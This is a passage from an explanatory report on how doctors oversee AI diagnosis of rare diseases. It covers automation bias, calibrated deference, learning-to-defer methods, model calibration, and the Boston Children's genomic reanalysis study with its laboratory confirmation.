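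Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better. The study used the same written cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial, and doctors without AI scored about the same in both. The new way of working therefore probably explains much of the improvement, although a comparison between separate trials can't prove it.

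Everett and colleagues found little overall difference between showing clinicians the AI's analysis first and showing it second, but their trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient. When the AI came second, its advice raised the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

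The trial also showed that a model's second opinion may not be independent of the doctor's. In a sample of cases where clinicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's list included all three 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. A doctor who treats the model's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own opinion repeated. A hospital could avoid this by running the model before anyone enters a diagnosis, then hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

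The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study were nearly all internists working on internal medicine cases, and they did well without AI, so they probably knew enough to judge many of the AI's criticisms. Physicians in the RareLens study, who reached a correct first-visit diagnosis in only 7% of rare cases when working alone, would have had less knowledge to draw on when judging an AI's answers.

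Tao, Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger trial in working clinics, described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026). They tested a chatbot called PreA with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before the appointment and gave the specialist a report with a suggested diagnosis and tests. Consultations shortened by 28.7%, from 4.4 minutes to 3.1.

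Tao and colleagues looked for copying by testing whether a classifier could tell notes by specialists who had received these reports from notes by those who had not. The classifier did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans.

This is good evidence that the specialists did not paste in the chatbot's conclusions, but weaker evidence that they reviewed those conclusions well. They spent about 15 seconds on each report, so some may have ignored the suggested diagnosis. The trial also had no planted errors. For common complaints, a specialist and a chatbot would often reach the same diagnosis independently, and the notes would then look the same whether or not the specialist had copied.

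### Which error a pooled edge makes worse

An experiment's design largely determines whether doctors are seen following bad advice or rejecting good advice, so we can't learn which error is more common by counting the experiments that found each one. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, which gave radiologists many chances to follow bad advice. Li and colleagues' model was wrong in 10% of cases, so physicians had far more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

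The timing of advice differed too. Physicians in the RareLens and orthopaedic studies gave their own answers first, which probably discouraged copying but also gave them a position to defend. In the mammography experiment, the suggestion was shown from the start. Everett and colleagues varied the order at random and found that it had only a modest effect, so timing probably isn't the whole explanation.

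When a model gains an advantage from pooling cases, doctors who rely on it too little lose more right answers, because the model is right in more of the disagreements. In the example at the start of this section, the model was right about 80 of 100 disputed cases, and the doctor who followed it half the time lost 40 right answers and accepted 10 wrong ones. If the model were right about 96, the same doctor would lose 48 and accept 2. These counts give every error equal weight, but one wrong answer that leads to dangerous treatment could do more harm than many missed diagnoses.

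Automation bias also becomes harder to prevent when a model diagnoses a disease the doctor has never seen. If the model wrongly diagnoses a common disease, the doctor may notice that the patient doesn't resemble others who had it. Without such patients to remember, the doctor is more likely to accept a wrong answer.

On present evidence, when the model is much better at diagnosis than the doctor, under-reliance causes more harm overall than over-reliance, even though the model's remaining errors are harder to catch. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore make the larger problem worse. But doctors who always followed the model would ignore what they know about the patient, so they need a way to decide case by case, which the next section discusses.

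### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a target in images miss it more often when it rarely appears. This low-prevalence effect matters for oversight because reviewers are looking for the model's mistakes, which become rarer as the model improves.

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 answers from a weak model, of which 300 are wrong, and catches 80% of the errors. The doctor corrects 240 and misses 60. A better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, but the doctor has become less watchful and catches half of them. In this invented example, patients are safer with the better model because only 10 wrong answers get through instead of 60. But the same 1,000 checks now correct 10 answers instead of 240.

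Most experiments on automation bias can't show this effect because errors, and often cancer itself, are too common in them. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* to study how high prevalence and AI affect radiologists. In the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, ordinary screening found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. A test set with many cancers may therefore make radiologists look more alert than they are in practice.

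MASAI also offers some reassurance. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI should have been higher if radiologists had stopped looking carefully wherever the AI found nothing. AI-supported reading also detected a larger share of cancers overall (80.5% against 73.8%).

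The MASAI trial shows that the whole screening programme worked at least as well with AI as without it, but it doesn't show that human review caught the AI's mistakes. Radiologists may have become less watchful while the AI found enough extra cancers to make up for it, so a programme could be safe even if its reviewers added very little.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who get used to a model may also do worse without it. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this from colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced a system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the system. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before it was introduced, and in 145 of 648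 (22.4%) in the three months after.

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not assign the system at random, and patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. Endoscopists might also have used the system for patients in whom they expected to find something, so that the patients examined without it had less to find. The study was too short to show whether the drop lasts.

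Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking results show that readers search less when the AI flags nothing, but only while the system is in use. They don't show whether the same readers would search less carefully once the system was turned off.

Colonoscopy is also a skill that endoscopists practise every day, unlike recognising a rare disease. A specialist who has never seen the HSPB8 myopathy can't lose the ability to recognise it, but could lose the habit of examining patients closely, noticing when findings don't fit, and working out which causes would explain them. An overseer who doesn't know the base rates can still check those parts of a diagnosis, so losing them would damage oversight more than losing knowledge that the model already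 has.

The danger may be greatest for doctors who never learn to work without a model. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline staff hired after the risk score was introduced would catch its errors as well as staff who had spent years reading the records themselves. Their data cover only the first 17 months of the tool's use, when much of the staff had previously worked without it. The same question applies to a young geneticist who has always started with the model's list of candidates. No study has yet followed such doctors through their training.

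## When a specialist should defer to the model

A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than a model still has to decide, for each patient, whether to follow it. The ideal is calibrated deference, which means following the model exactly when it is more likely than the doctor to be right. How to do that depends partly on why the model is worth trusting.

### Two kinds of expert

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes database-experts from analyst-experts. We trust a database-expert because it has more information than we do, and an analyst-expert because it is "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*). Hall was asking why beliefs should follow objective chances, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, but the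 distinction also applies to advisers.

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) gives a formula for deferring to each kind of adviser. Let P be the doctor's probabilities, P′ the model's, and H the diagnosis. Let X be the doctor's private evidence, meaning any relevant information about the case that the doctor has and the model lacks.

Database-expert: P(H | the model has P′) = P′(H)

Analyst-expert: P(H | the model has P′) = P′(H | X)

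If the model is a database-expert, the doctor adopts its probability as it stands. If the model is an analyst-expert, the doctor adopts the probability it would give if it also had the doctor's private evidence. The two rules give the same answer when the doctor has no private evidence.

Elga imagines a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that someone has been seeding the clouds. The person who seeded them should use the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding.

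The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor, but often only the doctor has examined the patient in the room. The model is therefore seldom a database-expert on that patient, meaning a source with more evidence about the case. It is useful as an analyst because its pooled cases show how much each finding should count.

### Adding a finding the model lacked

Suppose a model estimates a 70% probability that a patient has a muscle disease. The doctor then finds that the patient's ankle reflexes are normal, a finding nobody had entered in the file. In this invented example, 5% of patients with the disease have normal ankle reflexes, compared with 50% of similar patients without it. The likelihood ratio for normal reflexes is therefore 5% ÷ 50%, or 1/10.

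A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying by 1/10 gives 7 to 30, a probability of 7/37, or about 19%. This estimate combines the reflexes, which the model's 70% leaves out, with everything the model learned from other patients. A doctor who discarded the model's answer because of the reflexes would lose what it had learned and might fall back on a guess of 1%. At 19%, the disease is no longer the most likely explanation but may still deserve a test.

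The calculation would count some evidence twice if the reflexes overlapped with findings the model had already used, such as good strength in the calves. The simplest way to avoid this is to enter the new finding and run the model again. That fails if the program drops the finding, as DeepRare does when it can't match a phrase to a standard term, or if the doctor can't put the finding into words.

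A doctor's disagreement with the model is not itself private evidence. If the doctor has read the same file as the model and thinks the probability is 20%, the doctor has no new evidence to add and has only weighed the same evidence differently. A model with a large advantage from pooling cases will usually have weighed it better.

### When the ratio comes from the pool

The doctor in this example knew that 5% of patients with the disease have normal reflexes. A doctor who has never seen the disease wouldn't know that figure, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the table, the rate of normal reflexes among other patients stays at 50%.

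| Patients with the disease who have the finding | Likelihood ratio | The model's 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 19% |
| 12% | 0.24 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 70% |

Reading every published case may not settle the matter. If the published cases covered 24 patients, the number one review gives for Kyra's disease, and none had normal reflexes, the true rate of normal reflexes could still be as high as about 12%, so the doctor could justify 36% as well as any lower figure.

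The analyst-expert formula lets a doctor correct a model without knowing anything about the disease. The doctor reports an observation X, and P′(H | X) uses the model's estimate of how much X matters. But the doctor can't independently check that estimate, so this works only if the model is a good analyst.

The standard Bayesian account has trouble with diseases the doctor has never heard of. It requires the doctor to start with a probability for the disease and for each report the model might make about it. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that real people have no such probabilities for things they have never considered. In Roussos's alternative, the expert's report directly determines what the listener should believe afterwards, so the doctor needs no earlier opinion. The method also covers conditional reports, such as how likely the disease is if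 the reflexes are normal. However, Roussos argues that no account based on deference can resolve a disagreement between experts, so a doctor with two conflicting AI models would need another method.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Someone who hears that a forecaster expects it to rain eggplants should conclude that the forecaster is crazy. Doctors also need a limit on their deference to the model, but it is hard to set for rare diseases, because a correct diagnosis of a disease with a few dozen known patients can sound almost as far-fetched. It is safer for a doctor to reject a diagnosis because the facts rule it out than because it seems too rare.

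### The broken leg

In 1954, Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of private evidence, which is evidence that a person has and the model lacks. A formula predicts that a certain professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the formula.

People who have just broken a leg hardly ever go to the cinema that evening, so the likelihood ratio for going is close to zero, and we can know this without pooled cases. A doctor has comparably strong evidence against a disease when it can arise only from variants in one gene and a reliable test finds none of them. Normal reflexes are much weaker evidence, and estimating their weight requires data from other patients.

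The more confident the model is, the stronger the evidence needed to overrule it. To bring a probability of 70% below 50%, a finding must be more than 2.3 times as common in patients without the disease as in those with it. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as common, and at 99%, more than 99 times. If the model's probabilities are accurate, normal reflexes, which are 10 times as common in patients without the disease, justify overruling the model at 70% but not at 95% or 99%.

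People tend to find too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding a formula. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a statistical formula introduced more errors than they corrected. In the orthopaedic study in the previous section, physicians' overrides also left them less accurate than the model alone.

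That comparison is unfair to doctors in one respect, though. The orthopaedic physicians had only written cases, so they could not examine a patient and find a fact that the model lacked. Experiments of this kind show how well doctors reweigh evidence that the model already has, but provide little information about how well they use evidence that only they have.

When a doctor doesn't know all the causes at work in a patient, the frequency among similar patients is a better guide than a feeling that this one is different. Some clinicians reject this approach because they think frequencies can't apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't have an 80% chance of doing so, because that person's own life already determines the outcome. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but a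 doctor rarely knows all the causes that determine a patient's outcome.

Doctors can also misjudge how often a model is wrong. Elga considers someone who repeatedly disagrees with an equally good adviser, assumes the adviser made most of the mistakes, and concludes that the adviser is worse. Elga calls this absurd, because the disagreements alone don't show who was mistaken. A doctor who remembers ten patients for whom the model seemed wrong should count only those whose diagnosis was later established.

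### Testing whether doctors add information

A hospital can test whether its doctors' private evidence is useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called ExpertTest and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The researchers compared physicians' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a measure of risk.

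About 42% of the patients turned out to need admission because they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital after being sent home. The table compares the physicians with two simple rules based on the score.

| Who to admit | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
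| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On these figures, a hospital might decide that the physicians add nothing to the score. But accuracy can't settle that question, because a person can hold useful private evidence and still make poor use of the rest. ExpertTest instead asks whether the doctor's prediction Ŷ tells us anything about the outcome Y once we know the inputs X. If it doesn't, then

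Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that Y and Ŷ are independent among patients with the same inputs.

To test this, the researchers matched patients into pairs with identical values for all nine inputs, so no algorithm that uses only those inputs can tell paired patients apart. They then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs, 1,000 times over, and compared the number of errors each time with the original number. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping should reduce errors about as often as it increases them.

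Among 1,000 pairs of patients, swapping the two patients' treatment would have led to worse decisions in 42 pairs and better ones in only 2. In the other 956 it would have changed nothing, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, so physicians evidently knew something useful that was not in the score. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which worsen bleeding but are not among the score's nine inputs.

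This comparison used only nine inputs, however. A language model that reads the whole record might find the blood thinners there, which would reduce the physicians' advantage. The test also assumes that admitting patients doesn't itself change their recorded outcomes. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited here, because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment and the hospitals could see which discharged patients came back.

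ExpertTest shows that doctors add information on average, but an overseer needs to know for which patients they do, which is much harder to determine. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with a handful of members. With so many small groups, the physician's opinion will appear to help in some of them purely by chance.

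Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups to get around this. They put patients together if no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully predict which members of the group have the condition. Formally, a group S qualifies if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, they proved, a simple formula based on the expert's prediction Ŷ has a squared error at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than any of the algorithms.

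For example, suppose half of a group has a disease, no algorithm can tell which half (so α is 0), and the doctor is right about 80% of those with the disease and 80% of those without it. The best an algorithm can do is give everyone a 50% chance of disease, for a squared error of 0.25. The covariance between the doctor's answer and the truth is 0.15, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.15², or 0.09. Predicting 80% when the doctor says yes and 20% when the doctor says no reduces the error by exactly that amount, to 0.16.

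Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. Algorithms were at least as accurate as people overall, but human judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method could identify these patients in advance. Human judgement also added a good deal where several algorithms agreed. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so agreement among them is a poor reason to leave the doctor out.

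Doctors choose tests and treatments as well as making predictions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to actions. It examines whether college advisers' interventions predict how students do later in ways that administrative records can't explain. A hospital could study doctors' choice of tests in the same way.

### Learning to defer

Once a hospital knows that both the model and the doctor contribute something, it can train software to decide which of them should answer. In an older approach, rejection learning, the model passes a case to the doctor whenever it is not confident enough. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this ignores how good the doctor is. In their example, a model that often misses melanomas without pigment should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but not if the doctor misses them even more often.

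Their alternative, learning to defer, minimises the errors of the model and doctor together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss as

E[1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}]

Here x is the information the model has about the case, h(x) its diagnosis, m the doctor's diagnosis and y the truth. The software keeps the case when r(x) is 0 and passes it to the doctor when r(x) is 1. Each expression of the form 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the loss is simply the share of cases that end with a wrong answer. The best rule is to pass a case to the doctor when

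maxᵧ P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model's best diagnosis is correct, and the right side is the probability that the doctor's diagnosis M is correct. In an invented example with three equally common kinds of case, the rejection rule rejects any case in which the model is less than 70% likely to be correct.

| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Rejection rule picks | Learning to defer picks |
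|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | Model | Model |
| Rare disease | 60% | 40% | Doctor | Model |
| Depends on the examination | 80% | 92% | Model | Doctor |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 74% | 72% | 82% |

The rejection rule does worse than either the model or the doctor alone. It sends the doctor the rare diseases, which the doctor knows least about, and leaves the model to handle cases where the doctor has information the model lacks. A hospital policy of referring "uncertain" answers for human review could fail the same way.

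To learn the rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass to the doctor" as one more possible answer besides the diagnoses. The training loss falls as the system gives more probability to the correct diagnosis. On cases that the doctor got right, it also falls as the system gives more probability to passing. They proved that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

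A hospital could instead train the model by itself, estimate the doctor's accuracy separately and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a simple model's limited capacity. If the doctor already handles one group of patients perfectly, the model only needs to fit the others, but a model trained alone is fitted to all of them.

However the hospital trains it, the software receives only x. It can learn that doctors do well on a certain kind of case, but not that this patient's doctor has just found normal reflexes. If the software keeps the case and no doctor looks at it, the finding goes unnoticed. Learning to defer can therefore divide up the routine work, but doctors still need a way to reopen a case.

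### Too few cases to learn from

Learning to defer requires the information the model had, the true diagnosis, and the doctor's own answer for each training case. Hospitals rarely record the doctor's own answer separately from the final diagnosis. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data in their experiments because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

The shortage is much worse for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital has ten past patients with a rare disease, and the model was right about six and the doctor about two. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 83% for the model and from about 6% to 51% for the doctor. The intervals overlap, so the hospital can't be confident that the model is better at this disease. One hospital would probably have fewer than ten such patients, and many people with rare diseases never get a diagnosis that could be used to check the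 model's and the doctor's answers.

The orthopaedic study has the right kind of data, but it includes only one patient with each disease. It therefore can't show how well its 42 physicians would handle another patient with the same disease, and adding more physicians wouldn't change that.

The practical answer is to learn the rule for when to defer from broad groups of cases, such as all rare muscle diseases or all diagnoses with fewer than 50 published patients. Madras and colleagues also suggest combining data from many decision-makers, because people tend to make similar mistakes. But software trained this way is fitted to an average doctor and an average rare disease, so it may send a case away from the one specialist in the country who knows that disease.

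Recent papers address parts of the problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns systems that keep learning while the available experts change. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) concerns data in which some classes are much more common than others. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training when some experts' answers are missing, and another method that refers a case to several experts at once.

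*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes tests that resemble rare disease diagnosis. In one, the common classes have 500 training examples each and the rare ones have 50. In another, a simulated specialist was trained on every example from one area, such as tumours, but on only 10% or 20% of the examples from elsewhere. However, the researchers did not make rare cases scarce in the separate data used to train the system when to defer. A hospital would be short of rare cases at that stage too, and it will have fewer than 50 examples of most rare diseases.

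### What deference requires of the model

All of these methods depend on the model being calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given at 80%, for example, should be right about 80% of the time. If only half of the answers that the model gives at 70% are right, the normal reflexes in the earlier example should lower the probability to 9%, not 19%. If 90% are right, the figure should be 47%. An overconfident model would also keep cases that it should pass to the doctor.

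Roussos gives calibration as a reason to defer. If a forecaster's 30% predictions come true 30% of the time, a listener can treat the next one as a known 30% chance. Roussos adds that deferring to an imperfectly calibrated expert can still be sensible, because it may well beat one's own guess. This would often be true for a doctor who has no idea how common a disease is.

Being calibrated on average isn't enough for rare diseases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses with 80% confidence, 950 of common diseases and 50 of rare ones. If 779 of the common diagnoses and 21 of the rare ones are right, the model is right 80% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. But it is right about only 42% of the rare ones, where the doctor most needs to rely on its stated confidence.

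Current models are not well calibrated even in general. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found that the models, like people, were on average more confident than accurate. Models that reason step by step gave more finely graded confidence.

Adapting a model for medicine doesn't necessarily make it better at judging how likely each diagnosis is. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and scored how sensibly each one spread its confidence over four candidate diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 0.53 and 0.50. Several models adapted for medicine or radiology scored below zero because they gave a lot of probability to unacceptable diagnoses even when a plausible one was on the list. The four probabilities had to add up to 100%, so the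 models couldn't allow for the patient having something else, which may be the most important possibility for an undiagnosed patient with a rare disease.

In *DDX-TRACE*, performance differed little between cases labelled more common and those labelled rarer. This is encouraging, but the rarer cases in a general collection may not include diseases with only a few dozen known patients, and calibration could still differ between common and rare cases even if performance doesn't.

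The source of a confidence figure also matters. The probability that a language model gives to the next word is not the same as the probability of a disease. For example, a model could split its probability between "MFM13" and "HSPB8 myopathy", two names for the same disease, making its confidence in that diagnosis look too low. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of models' confidence in medical consultations, cites a paper whose title includes the phrase "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

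Developers of rare-disease systems are aware of the problem. Yang and colleagues connected RareSeek-R1 to its database of genes and diseases partly to improve calibration. Chen and colleagues measured how much the language models behind RareLens differ in their confidence about the same diagnosis, and how many different diagnoses they rank first for the same patient. Wide disagreement could give a doctor reason to doubt any one model's percentage, but agreement is less informative because the models were probably trained on many of the same case reports.

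Until developers can show that a system is calibrated on rare diseases, doctors have better reason to trust its ranking of possible diagnoses than its probability for each one. A doctor choosing which genetic test to order first mainly needs the most likely diagnosis near the top of the list, and an overconfident model can still provide that. But doctors need an accurate probability when deciding whether to start a dangerous treatment without a test.

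## Checking one answer with tests and sources

A doctor who can order a decisive test doesn't need an accurate probability from the model, because the test shows whether the proposed diagnosis is right, no matter who proposed it or why.

### Finding and checking

By the age of ten, Antony Wistaff had had more than 100 outpatient appointments at six specialty clinics of the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario and had visited its emergency department 30 times. Then the hospital's screening algorithm, ThinkRare, flagged his record for genetic testing. According to the hospital's account (CHEO, 2024), sequencing showed Chung-Jansen syndrome, which doctors had diagnosed in only about 400 people worldwide. A blood sample was enough for the diagnosis, and nobody at the hospital needed to have seen the syndrome before. Spichak reports that testing later found the same condition in Antony's mother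 and brothers.

Genetic diagnoses are often hard to find but easy to check. At OpenAI's public event, Beggs described how an analyst starts with a table of perhaps 500,000 differences between a patient's genome and the standard one. Filtering out changes common in the population still leaves up to 10,000 variants in 500 to 1,000 genes. Someone has to compare these with the patient's symptoms and the published research on each gene. But once someone has named a variant, a laboratory only has to check one place in the genome.

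The base rate matters less as the test gets better. Suppose a test detects 99% of people who have a disease and gives a false positive for 1 in 100,000 people who don't. Its likelihood ratio is 99% ÷ 0.001%, or 99,000. In the fifty-fold disagreement described earlier, the model started from prior odds of 1 to 4 and the overseer from 1 to 200. A positive result would take the model to 99.996% and the overseer to 99.8%, so they would effectively agree. If the test never gave a false positive, the base rate wouldn't affect how they read a positive result.

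The same test would not be decisive if a hospital gave it to everyone. Among 10 million people, a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 has 100 patients. The test would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag about 100 healthy people, so only about half of the positive results would be right. A confirmatory test therefore relies on someone first narrowing down who might have the disease, though rough narrowing is enough.

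### The Boston study

The study by Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI, which produced Kyra's diagnosis, is the fullest example of this kind of checking. The researchers gave 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature and reasons about what it finds.

For each case, the model received the patient's age and gender, their features described in standard terms, and sometimes a clinician's notes. It also received a filtered table of variants, which listed how rare each variant was, its predicted effect on the protein, any classification in the public database ClinVar, and the quality of the signal in each family member. Most cases included data from both parents. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give its evidence. According to Anthony, this took six to ten minutes per case.

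At least two members of the team then reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They used the rules of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP), which clinical laboratories use to sort variants by how likely they are to cause disease. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if the reviewers classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team returned the result to the family. The researchers set this definition in advance, according to the paper's abstract, which appears with a post by Najeeb (2026), *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*. The abstract also gives the confidence intervals in this table.

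| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9–7.5% |

OpenAI calls seven of the 18 rediscoveries, because someone outside the research team had already made the diagnosis but it was missing from the records the team reviewed. So only 11 of the 376 patients (2.9%) got a diagnosis that nobody had made before. The seven are still some of the study's best evidence for the method, because the model and its reviewers independently reached the same diagnoses.

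One of the early psychosis cases shows how different checking an answer can be from finding it. The variant table didn't list any large deletion. The model linked a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Whole-genome sequencing confirmed the deletion, 22q11.2, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. The reviewers therefore didn't have to decide how much weight the low-quality readings deserved, which few of them could have known.

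### Solved cases and confidence scores

Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team tried the workflow on patients whose diagnosis was known. The model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases in a mixed set, and gave the correct diagnosis both times for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Fifteen cases used long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in much longer pieces than the standard method. The model named the right gene in all 15 and both disease-causing copies in 12.

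These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers used the solved cases to improve their instructions to it. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI said at the public event that they looked for common mistakes and warned the model about them, and that the share of correct answers rose to 80 or 90%. The solved cases also revealed an error by the experts. Brownstein recalled an early set of 20 in which the model got 19 right. When the team looked again at the remaining case, they found that the patient had two genetic conditions and that only the model had noticed both.

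The model also gave each answer a confidence score. The lowest score for each solved case averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for those that were wrong or unknown. OpenAI says the scores were not calibrated but helped reviewers decide which candidates to look at first.

A score that is reliable on solved cases can be much less reliable on unsolved ones. In the set of 51 solved cases, the odds that the model was consistently right were 48 to 3, or 16 to 1. Among the unsolved cases, 18 led to a diagnosis and 358 did not, so the prior odds were about 1 to 20, roughly 320 times lower. Suppose that answers with a certain score were right 99% of the time on solved cases. If the score separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on unsolved cases, answers with that score would be right only about 24% of the time. Laboratory confirmation protected patients from this error,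 because a candidate needed it to become a diagnosis, whatever its score. But the reviewers could see the scores and may have given up too soon on a correct candidate with a low score, an error that laboratory confirmation couldn't prevent.

### The leads that came to nothing

The researchers did not measure how many false leads they followed or how much time the reviewers spent. This is the study's largest gap for oversight, because an ordinary hospital will not keep using a check that takes too long, even if it works.

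Beggs gives enough information for a rough estimate of the review time per diagnosis. The model usually nominated two to six possible changes per case, and sometimes none of them was right. Over 376 cases that makes about 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 for every diagnosis. If two reviewers had each spent ten minutes on every candidate, one diagnosis would have taken 14 to 42 hours of their combined time, or 84 to 250 hours if they had each spent an hour. The true figure could be lower if most candidates were easy to dismiss, but Brownstein says some variants take several hours to rule out.

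Other groups have measured at least part of this work. Rockowitz and colleagues' *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* describes a different workflow at the same hospital. It flagged 310 variants in 2,144 unsolved cases, according to a summary in Base by Base's *Episode 314*, and manual review cut these to 45 variants in 42 patients. The patients' own clinicians thought 33 of the candidates were very likely to be the cause, or about one in nine of the variants originally flagged. Rockowitz and colleagues also found that some of the clinicians had left and some of the patients were hard to reach, problems that accuracy figures don't measure.

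Talos, an open-source program that rechecks old genomes as knowledge grows, produces a much shorter list. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* describes a test on data from 1,089 people. Where both parents' genomes were available, Talos found 90% of the known diagnoses and returned an average of 1.3 variants per case. Among 4,735 undiagnosed people, it led to 241 diagnoses (5.1%), according to Lab Manager's *Automated Genomic Reanalysis Helps Laboratories Scale Rare Disease Diagnostics*. More than a third of those diagnoses depended on links between genes and diseases that researchers established after the original test.

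The patients differed, so comparing 5.1% with 4.8% doesn't show which tool is better. The figures do suggest that much of the benefit in Boston came from looking again with newer knowledge, which can also be done without a language model. Talos keeps its list short, but it can miss diagnoses as a result. Microsoft's *Talos* identifies human review time as the limiting factor in reanalysis, and the program's documentation, from Population Genomics, recommends it for users who prefer specificity to sensitivity. Talos doesn't look for new disease genes or for some kinds of variant, such as short repeated sequences. It would be unlikely to propose anything as strange as a deletion that is missing from the data.

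### Base rates inside the classification rules

When a laboratory confirms a variant, it shows only that the patient carries it. To decide whether the variant was harmful, the reviewers used the ACMG/AMP rules, which contain a great deal of pooled knowledge.

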